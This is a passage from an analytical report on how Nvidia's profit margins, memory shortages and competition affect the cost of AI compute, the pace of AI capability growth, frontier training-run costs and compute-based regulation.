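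Nesov later accepted that the budgets of the largest AI companies would probably keep growing by about 10% a year even after a slowdown, which would make compute grow about 1.55-fold a year. At that rate, removing Nvidia's margin would save nine months. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown no sign of such a slowdown so far, and their spending on compute is still growing at least threefold a year.

### From compute to capability

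A two-month delay in compute could delay AI capabilities by more or less than two months. Extra compute might not help much if another input ran short, and Nesov expected developers to run out of natural text to train on by the end of the decade. But extra compute could help more than the formula implies if developers used it to find better algorithms.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled both training and algorithms. They measured capability using the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

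Their model has two equations:

*time horizon = F(A × C)*

*yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

*C* is the compute used for training and *E* is the compute used for experiments. *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling *A* is worth as much as doubling training compute. *F* converts the product *AC* into a time horizon. The exponent *λ* controls how strongly additional experiments speed up the search for better algorithms, and *β* controls how much harder further percentage improvements become as algorithms get better.

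When *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at *λ/β* times that rate, measured in logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for training and for experiments grow together. They infer that *F* is a power law because total compute and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates. The time horizon's logarithmic growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the time horizon would take 14 months to double instead of seven.

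In this model, progress depends only on compute, so a fixed difference in price delays capability by as long as it delays compute. A developer that always had 1.24 times as much compute would eventually be two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

The paper's estimates give almost the same answer. The time horizon has an elasticity of about 0.454 with respect to training compute, so 24% more compute lengthens it by about 10%. With *λ/β* at about 0.95, better algorithms found through extra experiments eventually add almost another 10%. A model that could manage a ten-hour task could then manage one of about twelve hours, an increase that takes 1.9 months at the 2019–2025 pace.

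Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and the time horizon using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, and 95% when they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute.

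The test covers only two families, and the researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from its scores on other benchmarks. Gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. If that pattern holds at the frontier, extra compute would lengthen the time horizon less than estimated above.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, that milestone would come seven years later than the past trend implies. When they allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

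These delays are much longer than any in the table because slower growth adds to the delay every year. More distant milestones are delayed more, since more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. A lower chip price would bring a one-time gain that makes up for only part of such a delay.

### Fewer experiments, slower algorithms

AI researchers usually test an idea by training models with and without it, often at several sizes. A developer with less compute has to drop some ideas or test them on models too small to give reliable results. Experiments take up most of a developer's research compute, so higher prices probably limit experiments more than they limit the final training run.

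How much this slows algorithmic progress depends on whether compute or researchers are the main limit. The model above includes only compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, using an earlier estimate that gives them about two thirds of the weight in finding better algorithms and compute one third. With researchers included, 24% more compute for experiments eventually makes algorithms 7% more efficient, compared with 23% in the main model.

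The delay changes less than this difference might suggest. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year regardless of chip prices, the two-month delay at 3.55-fold growth falls to about 1.7 months. For the same reason, halving compute growth would slow time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

AI systems that do research could make the compute-only version more realistic. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Coding agents run on accelerators, so cheaper compute would buy more research labor as well as more experiments. But agents might also get so good at choosing experiments that they need less compute for each discovery, which would make chip prices matter less.

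Whitfill and colleagues also assume there won't be a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. If one began, neither their model nor the delays in the table would apply.

Algorithms may take time to respond to a change in price. In the model, they make half the adjustment within months while compute grows quickly. Until they adjust, 24% more compute helps only through larger training runs, and the gain is worth about one month instead of two. The first commenter on Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its current rate. If the response is that slow, the rise in Nvidia's margin in 2023 and 2024 may not yet have had its full effect.

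More recent data raise some doubt about how closely capability follows compute. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Growth in training compute does not seem to have sped up as much. The new training method probably caused much of the change, though developers may have needed a lot of compute to discover it and make it work. If growth in the time horizon sped up by the same proportion for reasons unrelated to compute, the delay from Nvidia earning a 75% margin instead of 50% would fall from two months to less than one.

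## Do Nvidia's profits also speed up scaling?

Nvidia spends part of its profit in ways that help AI developers get more compute. It designs new chips every year, orders memory years in advance and invests in its customers. This spending probably doesn't speed up scaling as much as high prices slow it down, because Nvidia could have paid for all of its research, and probably most of its orders, at a much lower margin. The strongest argument for high profits is that they make Nvidia willing to order more than it is sure to sell.

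### Paying for the next chip

NVIDIA's quarterly spending on research and development doubled in less than two years. It rose from $3.4 billion in the quarter to October 2024 to $4.7 billion a year later, $6.3 billion in the quarter to April 2026, and $7.1 billion in the quarter to July 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Revenue grew 2.7-fold over the same period, so research and development fell from 9.7% of revenue to 7.3%.

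This money supports a new product generation every year. Kerravala lists Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. The GB300 offered 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did in early 2023. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin cuts the cost of a token 35-fold compared with Blackwell Ultra. That is presumably a best case, since the early SemiAnalysis tests found a fivefold gain over the GB200 on one model. Some of these gains come from TSMC and the memory makers, which fund research from their own margins.

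Nvidia did not need a 75% margin to afford this. If it had sold the same products at a 50% margin in the October 2026 quarter, its revenue would have been about $58 billion instead of $116 billion, and its gross profit would have been $29 billion. After paying all $9.2 billion of its operating expenses, it would have had $20 billion left.

Much of the profit went to shareholders. NVIDIA paid them $28.1 billion that quarter through dividends and share buybacks, which was three times its operating expenses. It had paid them $41.1 billion in the whole previous fiscal year. In September, its board approved another $150 billion of buybacks.

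A small part of Nvidia's buybacks is effectively a research cost, because the company pays its engineers partly in shares. In the six months to July 2026, it bought back 203 million shares and issued 46 million to staff, after withholding some for tax. A little under a quarter of the buybacks therefore only offset shares issued to employees.

A company that has enough cash for research won't necessarily do it. It invests in a better chip because it expects to earn more by doing so, and a lower margin could reduce that reward. But Nvidia designed the H100 when its overall margin was about 65% and its profits were far smaller. *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks* (Tully, 2025) reports that the company earned only $4.4 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023. The prospect of large profits may have encouraged Nvidia's investors in those years, but the profits came later.

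Nvidia also uses its profits to buy technology. In the six months to July 2026, it paid $2.9 billion under a license agreement with Groq, a start-up whose chips generate text very quickly. By August, Nvidia was producing racks of Groq chips to work alongside its GPUs. The deal probably got Groq's design to customers sooner. It also gave Nvidia a stake in the success of a company that Tully had listed among Nvidia's challengers nine months earlier.

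### Would rivals have done the research anyway?

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) is the best-known economic study of this question in the chip industry. It models the market for PC processors from 1993 to 2004, in which Intel and AMD choose their prices and research spending and buyers decide when to upgrade. It estimates that processors would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD, but that higher prices would have cost buyers about $12 billion a year.

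In this model, Intel keeps innovating without a rival because processors last for years, so it has to compete with the chips it has already sold. Without AMD, it can also keep more of the gain from making a better chip.

Even if the result applied fully to Nvidia, the benefit would be too small to make up for the higher price. If compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, 4.2% faster innovation would raise this to 1.42-fold. Cutting Nvidia's margin to 50% would immediately give buyers 24% more compute per dollar of construction cost, and the faster innovation would take about 15 years to catch up. To catch up within five years, the extra profit would have to raise the yearly improvement to 1.46-fold.

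The result probably doesn't fully apply to Nvidia. Most buyers of PC processors already owned one, while most buyers of AI accelerators are adding to what they have, so Nvidia has less need to outdo its old chips. That need is stronger at sites that have no spare power and can grow only by replacing old hardware.

Intel's later history also suggests that a dominant chipmaker's profits don't necessarily speed up progress. For about ten years, while AMD was weak, Intel's mainstream desktop processors had no more than four cores. AMD released an eight-core competitor in 2017, and Intel moved to six cores within months. Intel was also struggling with its manufacturing in those years, so lack of competition can't explain all of the slow progress.

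In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that innovation among British companies was highest at intermediate levels of competition. Companies close to their rivals innovate to get ahead, while those far behind may give up if the prize for catching up is small. Google's TPU v7 roughly matches Nvidia's Blackwell in speed per dollar of production cost, so more competition between the two companies would probably encourage both to do more research. But a start-up with no customers might need the prospect of high margins to begin.

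High margins have given Nvidia's customers a reason to design their own chips. Tully quotes Andy Jassy of Amazon calling Nvidia's products "pricey" and promising that AI would become cheaper. Suppose a company can spend $2 billion a year on its own design and have a partner supply the chips at a 60% margin. Each chip costs $8,750 to make, so the company pays the partner about $21,900. If Nvidia sells an equivalent chip for $35,000, a 75% margin, the company saves about $13,100 per chip and recovers its design costs at about 150,000 chips a year. If Nvidia's margin were 65%, it would charge $25,000, and the company would need 640,000 chips a year to recover those costs.

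According to an analyst on Nvidia's earnings call, OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing chips by August 2026, and OpenAI had claimed that its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Nvidia's Blackwell. Jensen Huang replied that many such chips run models rather than train them, and work for only one cloud or service. Even if he is right, these chips could free Nvidia's GPUs for training.

So Nvidia's margin has paid for some research that Nvidia didn't do. It is hard to say how much that research has added. Google was using TPUs in 2016, before the AI boom raised Nvidia's margin. Separate teams will also solve some of the same problems, and their chips compete for the same memory and TSMC factories.

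### Ordering memory years ahead

Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that they had reached $390 billion by the next set of results. *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* (Peddie) quotes Colette Kress as saying that the first increase was mainly for memory. At the October quarter's production costs, $390 billion would cover more than three years of output, but much less if sales keep growing.

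Of the $279 billion promised by July, $92 billion was for the rest of the fiscal year ending in January 2027, $87 billion for the year after and $88 billion for the year after that. Only $12 billion was for later years, although the agreements run to the end of the decade.

Orders like these can persuade a supplier to build. Suppose a memory maker is considering a $20 billion factory that will bring in $30 billion if AI demand stays strong and $10 billion if it doesn't. Building makes sense only if the chance of strong demand is above 50%. If Nvidia's orders ensure that the factory brings in at least $16 billion, that threshold falls to about 29%.

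A high margin makes Nvidia more willing to take on this risk. Suppose Nvidia sells a product for $100 and the parts cost $25. Ordering one set of parts too many costs Nvidia $25, while ordering one too few costs it $75 of profit, so it should keep ordering until the chance of selling one more product falls to 25%. At a price of $50, either mistake costs $25, so it should stop when that chance falls to 50%.

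If demand follows a bell curve around a forecast of 100,000 products, with a standard deviation of 20,000, Nvidia should order parts for about 113,000 products at the higher price and 100,000 at the lower one. A higher price therefore encourages Nvidia to order more parts, even though it leads developers to reserve less capacity.

However, the lower price would also raise demand. If GPUs were half the price, buyers with fixed budgets would want 24% more of them, so Nvidia would order about 124,000, compared with 113,000 at the higher price. The higher margin leads to larger orders only if demand is very hard to predict. If the standard deviation around the original forecast were 40,000, Nvidia would order 127,000 at the higher price, slightly more than at the lower one. Demand in 2029 could easily be that uncertain, but demand for next year is much more predictable because customers' forecasts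 already exceed what Nvidia can supply.

Nvidia also needs enough money to survive its mistakes. In the six months to July 2025 it took a charge of $3.1 billion for supplies it had agreed to buy but no longer needed. Its gross profit in that period was $60.5 billion, and half of that could also have absorbed the charge.

Customers could have made some of these promises to suppliers themselves. Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion on capital investment in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Customers already carry part of the risk. Amazon has agreed to install another two million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, and customers paid Nvidia $15.6 billion in advance in the six months to July 2026. But a small cloud company can't easily order memory three years ahead, while Nvidia can sell the chips to another customer if one drops out. Without Nvidia, suppliers would probably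 have received fewer long-term orders from the half of the market made up of smaller customers.

Nvidia's promised purchases add less capacity than their growth suggests. Memory prices rose sixfold in a year, so Nvidia may be paying much more per unit as well as ordering more units. In some cases it can also cancel or reschedule before placing a firm order, so suppliers can rely less on the promise when deciding whether to build more capacity.

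Large orders can also shut out rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchasing effectively denies rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. While factories are full, Nvidia's orders mostly affect who gets the chips, since memory that goes into a GPU can't go into a TPU. The orders increase total supply only once suppliers have built new capacity, and most of the 2026 orders are too recent to have had that effect.

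### Money for customers

Nvidia also supports its customers financially. By August 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI developers. That is well short of the plan it announced in September 2025, which Tully describes as an investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI alone. Since then Nvidia has relied more on guarantees, which are promises to pay if a customer can't.

| Form of support | Amount | Status |
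|---|---|---|
| Shares in frontier AI developers | Nearly $50 billion | Invested by August 2026 |
| Further investments in AI developers, financiers and other private companies | $25 billion | Promised as of July 2026, with conditions |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's data centers in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Takes effect in stages, the first expected in the fiscal year that starts in early 2028 |
| Other guarantees | Up to $13 billion | Depends on customers failing to pay |
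| Credit support for another frontier developer | Nearly 2 gigawatts of compute | Announced in August 2026 |
| Financing from six investment firms | More than $500 billion | A target, using other investors' money |

Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Kress has since said the company will stay selective about future financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

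When Nvidia invests in a developer and the money comes back as payment for GPUs, the developer gets a discount only if Nvidia pays more for its shares than other investors would. Under the 2025 OpenAI plan, Nvidia would have invested in stages, receiving shares in return for $10 billion for about every $30 billion spent on its chips. If the $10 billion had been a gift, it would have cut the price of the chips by about a third. If other investors would have paid $9 billion for the same shares, the discount would have been $1 billion, or about 3%. If they would have paid the full $10 billion, there would have been no discount.

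Nvidia has made money on its investments so far, so they have not been gifts to developers. It reported gains of $23.7 billion on its shareholdings in the six months to July 2026, and spent $42.4 billion on shares in the same period. Developers could probably have raised much of that money elsewhere, since Nvidia says venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026.

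A guarantee instead lets a developer borrow on better terms. In Anthropic's data center deal, the interest rate is 5.75% on the debt that Broadcom supported and 8.5% on the rest. Over 20 years, the lower rate reduces yearly payments by about 19%. The Ohio guarantee covers land, power and buildings, which make up about a fifth of the yearly cost of compute in Epoch AI's model. A similar reduction there would make compute only about 4% cheaper. Nvidia's gross profit on GPUs is about 35% of the same yearly cost, and 29% of the construction cost.

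The Broadcom deal also suggests that suppliers don't need Nvidia's margin to offer this kind of support. Broadcom earns about 60% on TPUs, and its $30 billion guarantee was larger than all of Nvidia's guarantees apart from the one for Ohio.

Guarantees may matter more for getting a site built at all. Huang said customers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years in advance. The first stage in Ohio would give OpenAI about 4.25 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs per generation. If power is still scarce when the site opens, the site could add compute that a lower GPU price would not have. But Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute soon, so OpenAI might have found another way to pay for the site.

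While chips are scarce, Nvidia's money affects frontier training mainly by changing who gets them. Nvidia expects about a quarter of its sales next year to come from AI developers it supports financially. If those developers would otherwise have bought fewer GPUs, the support moves chips from ordinary cloud services to frontier AI, even if total chip output stays the same.

Nvidia's support for neoclouds could instead slow frontier scaling. Nvidia reassures their lenders by promising to pay for part of a data center's capacity if nobody else rents it. Some neocloud capacity goes to OpenAI, but much of it serves start-ups, other businesses and national AI projects.

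Nvidia's help also comes with conditions. OpenAI's leases in Ohio last 20 years and allow only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions. If custom chips become much cheaper than Nvidia's, OpenAI will have to put most of them somewhere else.

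## What would a more competitive market do to the cost of compute?

Stronger competition would probably cut the cost of training compute by 10% to 20% once suppliers can make enough memory and chips, and by much less before then. During a shortage, suppliers of the scarcest input can take most of the margin that Nvidia loses. For example, Nvidia expects its margin to fall this winter because memory costs more, but this won't lower prices for its customers.

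### What rivals have won so far

A developer that wants to avoid Nvidia's usual price can use Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, buy GPUs from AMD, or design its own chip. It can also threaten to do any of these when it negotiates with Nvidia. The table lists the main arrangements as of late 2026.

| Developer and supplier | Arrangement | Known effect on price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google | More than a million TPUs, including an estimated 600,000 rented for $42 billion | About $1.60 per chip-hour, or 22% to 37% less than Nvidia per useful FLOP at equal utilisation |
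| Anthropic and Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium | No public price; Amazon's claims for Trainium2 imply about 23% less than comparable GPUs |
| OpenAI and Amazon | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium from 2027 | No public price |
| OpenAI and AMD | $90 billion of hardware, with a warrant for AMD shares | Depends on AMD's share price |
| OpenAI and Nvidia | A credible threat to use TPUs | A discount of about 30%, by one estimate |
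| OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño | Announced by August 2026 | None known |

The AMD figure comes from *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), which classes the deal as an announced agreement. A warrant is a right to buy shares on fixed terms, and here it works like a rebate. If OpenAI bought all $90 billion of hardware and the warrant were worth $20 billion, the hardware would effectively cost 22% less.

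OpenAI's 30% discount would reduce Nvidia's margin on those sales from 75% to 64%. But it is unclear how OpenAI got the discount. Six months after that estimate, Nishball and colleagues at the same research firm wrote that Nvidia charges hyperscalers, small clouds and governments similar prices for GPUs. The saving may have come in another form, such as an investment on generous terms, which would not appear in Nvidia's gross margin.

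Competition has had little visible effect on Nvidia's sales. In the October 2026 quarter, its revenue from AI clouds, industry and other businesses rose 195% to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Total data center revenue rose 110%, so sales to hyperscalers must have grown only about 70%. Several hyperscalers design their own chips, which might explain the difference. But *Nvidia postQ* (Kyal, 2026) reports that hyperscale sales had grown 102% in the previous quarter, and one slower quarter could just reflect which customers had data centers ready.

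### How far could rivals push the price down?

Nvidia can charge more than a rival only up to the point where switching becomes worthwhile. Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, estimates that a newcomer would pay $42,000 to $50,000 per chip for its own accelerator with roughly the specifications of Nvidia's Rubin, compared with $58,000 to $78,000 for Nvidia's chip. The newcomer's cost includes a share of the design work.

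The newcomer's software would be less mature, so its chips would achieve 45% to 55% of their peak memory bandwidth, compared with about 60% for Nvidia's. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory, and it usually limits how fast a model generates text. At 50%, replacing one Nvidia chip would take 1.2 of the newcomer's, at a cost of about $50,000 to $60,000.

To match that, Nvidia would have to cut its price by 13% if the lower estimates are right and 23% if the higher ones are. Its margin would fall from 75% to between 68% and 71%, and a data center would cost 5% to 9% less. These numbers apply to running models. They are only a rough guide to the cost of training, which depends more on arithmetic speed and networking.

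Google and Amazon have been designing chips for years and can undercut Nvidia by more. But a seller that already has buyers for all its chips has little reason to cut prices sharply. If Google can rent out every TPU it installs for slightly less than the Nvidia equivalent, charging much less would only reduce its revenue. Large price cuts are more likely when several suppliers have chips they can't sell.

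### Memory takes a growing share

Rivals can avoid Nvidia's margin, but they buy memory from the same three companies as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the parts in each accelerator designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and multiplied it by the number produced. Memory rose from 52% of the total cost in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and the processor stayed at 13% to 14%.

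Total spending on these parts grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for two thirds of the increase. Some of the added memory spending paid for more memory per chip, since a GB300 has 288 gigabytes and a B200 has 192.

Memory's share probably did increase. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, its share was 48% to 56% in early 2024 and 60% to 67% in late 2025. These ranges overlap only if Epoch AI's estimates for memory and for every other part are wrong in opposite directions.

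Those figures end before most of the recent price increases. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Prices for high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in accelerators, have risen more slowly, but Micron has now sold most of its 2027 supply at much higher prices, according to 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. Micron expects this to narrow the profitability gap between the two. High-bandwidth memory has therefore been less profitable than ordinary DRAM, and its price may rise further.

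The table shows how higher prices have helped Micron. The figures for the last quarter come from 鲍, and the margins exclude stock-based pay and a few other items.

| Micron's quarter ending | Revenue | Adjusted gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $9.3 billion | 39.0% |
| August 2025 | $11.3 billion | 45.7% |
| February 2026 | $23.9 billion | 74.9% |
| May 2026 | $41.5 billion | 84.9% |
| September 2026 | $54.2 billion | 87.0% |

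Micron's gross margin is now higher than Nvidia's. Between the May quarters of 2025 and 2026, Micron's revenue rose 4.5-fold while its production costs rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion (Micron, 2026). If its margin had stayed the same, its revenue in the 2026 quarter would have been about $10 billion at those costs, instead of $41 billion. The additional $31 billion or so came from higher prices and perhaps a more valuable mix of products.

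These accounts include memory for phones, cars and ordinary computers, but the unit that sells memory to cloud companies also had a gross margin of 83%. Even before the largest price increases, SK Hynix had an operating margin of 47% in the third quarter of 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results*. Micron's was 81% a year later.

Some of this money pays for more memory. Micron spent $19.6 billion on factories and equipment in the nine months to May 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier. Customers have also started paying far ahead. Micron's long-term obligations to customers under contracts, which include advance payments, rose from $0.6 billion to $12.9 billion in a single quarter. A dollar that moves from Nvidia to a memory maker might therefore do more to end the shortage than it would have at Nvidia. But Matsuoka expects little new factory capacity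 before 2027 or 2028, and Micron expects supply to become even tighter in both years, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

More competition between chip designers could also push memory prices up. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia gets favourable prices on one type of memory module because it is the only large buyer. If six companies wanted the same modules, the makers could get them to bid against each other. This effect is probably smaller for high-bandwidth memory, because Google and Amazon are already large buyers and the price depends mostly on total demand.

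### A lower margin without a lower price

In August 2026, Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 74% for the October quarter and warned that memory would put pressure on it. The actual margin was 74.8%, but the forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 is 71% to 72%. Nvidia expects the price increases due in February to bring the margin back to between 72% and 73% over the following fiscal year.

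The table follows a product that sold for $100 in October, using the middle of each forecast. It assumes that Nvidia's prices stay the same until February and that production costs then stop rising. The last row shows what would have happened if competition had reduced the margin instead.

| | Price | Production cost | Nvidia's gross profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 quarter | $100 | $25.20 | $74.80 | 74.8% |
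| January 2027 quarter | $100 | $28.50 | $71.50 | 71.5% |
| Year from February 2027 | $103.60 | $28.50 | $75.10 | 72.5% |
| Competition cuts the margin | $88.40 | $25.20 | $63.20 | 71.5% |

If production costs stayed the same, a margin of 71.5% would cut the buyer's price by almost 12%. Under Nvidia's forecast, the buyer saves nothing at first and then pays nearly 4% more. Nvidia's margin ends up lower than it was in October, but its profit per product is about the same because it passes on slightly more than the extra cost.

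Buyers would have paid more if Nvidia had kept its margin at 74.8%. It would have had to raise the price by 13%, because each extra dollar of cost would have added about $4 to the price. Nishball and colleagues assume that one kind of memory in Vera Rubin costs Nvidia about $10 a gigabyte. A buyer would pay $40 a gigabyte at a 75% margin, $25 at 60%, and $10 if Nvidia passed the memory on at cost.

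Vera Rubin should still make compute cheaper, but because of its design, not because of the fall in Nvidia's margin.

### Who else could take the savings?

TSMC could charge more too. Nvidia, AMD, and the companies that help Google and Amazon make their chips all want capacity on its N3 process, and Nishball and colleagues think that capacity may be the tightest limit on supply. TSMC has still kept its prices fairly stable, which they think is because it prefers steady relationships with customers to the highest possible profit in a boom, partly to avoid trouble with regulators.

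Higher TSMC prices could help Nvidia. If the processor is 13% of production cost, doubling its price would add about $3 to the cost of an Nvidia product that sells for $100. A rival that earns a 50% margin has $50 of production costs for every $100 of sales, so the same increase would add about $6.50. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that TSMC should charge more, and Nishball and colleagues think he wanted to make it harder for competitors with less money to compete.

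Cloud companies could also keep some of the savings before they reach developers. Nishball and colleagues calculated that a neocloud needs to charge at least $4.92 an hour for a Vera Rubin GPU to earn its usual return of about 15.6% a year. At $12.25 an hour, a developer would pay the same for each unit of training speed as it pays on a GB300. Any price in between leaves both the cloud company and the developer better off. At $8, the cloud company would earn 38% a year and the developer would still save about a third. When customers are queuing, the price is likely to move towards the top of that range.

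Anthropic's deal with SpaceX may be an example of this. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic pays about $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a data center with more than 200,000 accelerators. That would be up to $8.60 per chip-hour, more than five times the estimated rate for Google's TPUs, even though SpaceX's AI business bought the chips before memory prices rose. The price is so high that the payment may well cover other capacity too.

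More companies are entering the cloud business, which should eventually force cloud companies to pass on more of their chip savings to customers. Meta is setting up a unit to rent out computing capacity, and shares in neoclouds fell sharply after the news.

Developers have also kept some of the gains. By May 2026, Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models had risen from 38% to more than 70% within a few months, according to Nishball and colleagues. Better software and newer chips had made each token cheaper to produce, while customers kept paying for the best models. Some of that profit can pay for training, even if hardware prices never fall.

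### Three ways the margin could fall

The effect on compute depends on why Nvidia's margin falls and what is happening to supply at the time. Suppose a data center now costs $100, with $40 going to GPUs and $60 to everything else. The GPUs contain $6 of memory and $4 of other parts, which leaves Nvidia $30. The table shows three cases in which Nvidia's margin falls to 50%.

| | Memory cost | GPU price | Total cost | What a renter pays | New compute, relative to now |
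|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $6 | $40 | $100 | $100 | 1.00 times |
| Competition during a shortage | $12 | $32 | $92 | $100 | 1.00 times |
| Competition after supply catches up | $6 | $20 | $80 | $80 | 1.25 times |
| AI budgets fall by 40% | $3 | $14 | $74 | $74 | 0.81 times |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. They include a cloud company's normal profit in the cost and assume developers spend their whole budget when supply allows.

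During a shortage, rivals' orders help to double the price of memory. Nvidia's profit falls by $14, of which $6 goes to memory makers and $8 to the owner of the data center. A developer that owns its data centers saves 8%, but one that rents saves nothing while other customers are waiting for the same machines. No extra compute gets built. If the memory cost more than $16, GPUs would be more expensive than they are now, even at a 50% margin.

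Once supply catches up, memory makers can no longer raise their prices whenever chip designers order more, and cloud companies with unused capacity have to compete for customers, so developers get the full saving. Competition would probably have its largest effect on training then, but supply may not catch up before 2028. SK Hynix's managers have warned that the memory shortage could last until 2030.

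**If demand falls,** compute becomes cheapest, but the industry builds less of it. Existing machines could become even cheaper than the table shows. On Matsuoka's assumptions, a GB300 costs its owner about $2.75 an hour, including the purchase price spread over four years. Only $0.40 of that is for power and operations. An owner with no better offer would gain from renting it out at any price above $0.40, so rents could fall by as much as 85%.

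In a crash, a developer that still had money could afford a very large training run, at least until its competitors tried to do the same. But cloud companies would stop ordering new machines, and growth in compute would slow a few quarters later. Matsuoka puts the chance of a crash at 25%, based on personal judgment rather than the model.

For 2027, the shortage case looks the most realistic. Memory makers have already sold much of that year's supply, and Nvidia is raising prices.

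### What might a frontier run cost in 2030?

Matsuoka's paper, published in July 2026, projects that a frontier training run will cost $18 billion in 2030 if memory prices return to normal from 2028, and $38 billion if the shortage continues. Both estimates start from $1.5 billion in 2026 and assume that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The cost of each FLOP falls by 25% a year in the first case and 10% in the second:

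*cost in 2030 = $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ ≈ $18.5 billion*

Replacing 0.75 with 0.90 gives $38 billion.

The starting figure is high for a single final run, but possible. At $2.75 per GPU-hour, 100,000 GB300s would cost about $600 million for 90 days, and $1.5 billion would pay for seven and a half months. A run on several hundred thousand GPUs would reach that amount much sooner.

The gap between the two projections is harder to defend. At the two rates of improvement, a FLOP would cost 73% more in a shortage by 2029. But Matsuoka also assumes that a new accelerator would cost $86,000 that year in a shortage and $64,000 otherwise, a difference of only 34%. With that difference, the 2030 run would cost about $25 billion instead of $38 billion.

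A 10% yearly improvement also looks too pessimistic. The capital cost of a given amount of performance roughly halved between the GB300 and Vera Rubin, even though memory prices were rising very quickly. Much of that improvement came from a new chip design, and there is no obvious reason why scarce memory would stop designs from improving.

How fast developers increase their training compute matters more than either assumption about memory:

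| Growth in training compute | Cost per FLOP falls 25% a year | Cost per FLOP falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| 2.5-fold a year | $18 billion | $38 billion |
| 3.3-fold a year | $56 billion | $117 billion |

The 2.5-fold rate is close to how fast the whole industry's computing capacity has grown recently, but frontier developers have been growing faster. At 3.3-fold a year, even the cheaper run would cost $56 billion, which developers might not be able to pay. If competition halved GPU prices, Matsuoka's $18.5 billion run would cost about $15 billion, and the $56 billion run would cost about $45 billion.

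## What do accelerator prices mean for rules based on compute?

Cheaper accelerators lower the cost of a training run of a given size, so more developers cross the compute thresholds in AI laws. For a developer with a fixed budget, a 20% fall in the price of compute increases the amount it can buy by about as much as seven months of ordinary progress in chips. Governments can raise the price of compute through export charges, tariffs or taxes. A small compute tax could pay for far more oversight than the United States now funds, but only a very high or steadily rising one would slow frontier training much.

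### Why regulators count compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. A government can stop a buyer from getting chips, while anyone can copy an algorithm. Developers can measure and report the compute they use. And only a few companies control the main steps in designing and making advanced chips.

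Compute is still only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, because better data and algorithms can make a model more capable without more compute. It placed 10²⁵ FLOP at the frontier of the time and 10²⁶ above it. By mid-2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the frontier had passed both figures.

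### Which thresholds apply?

| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
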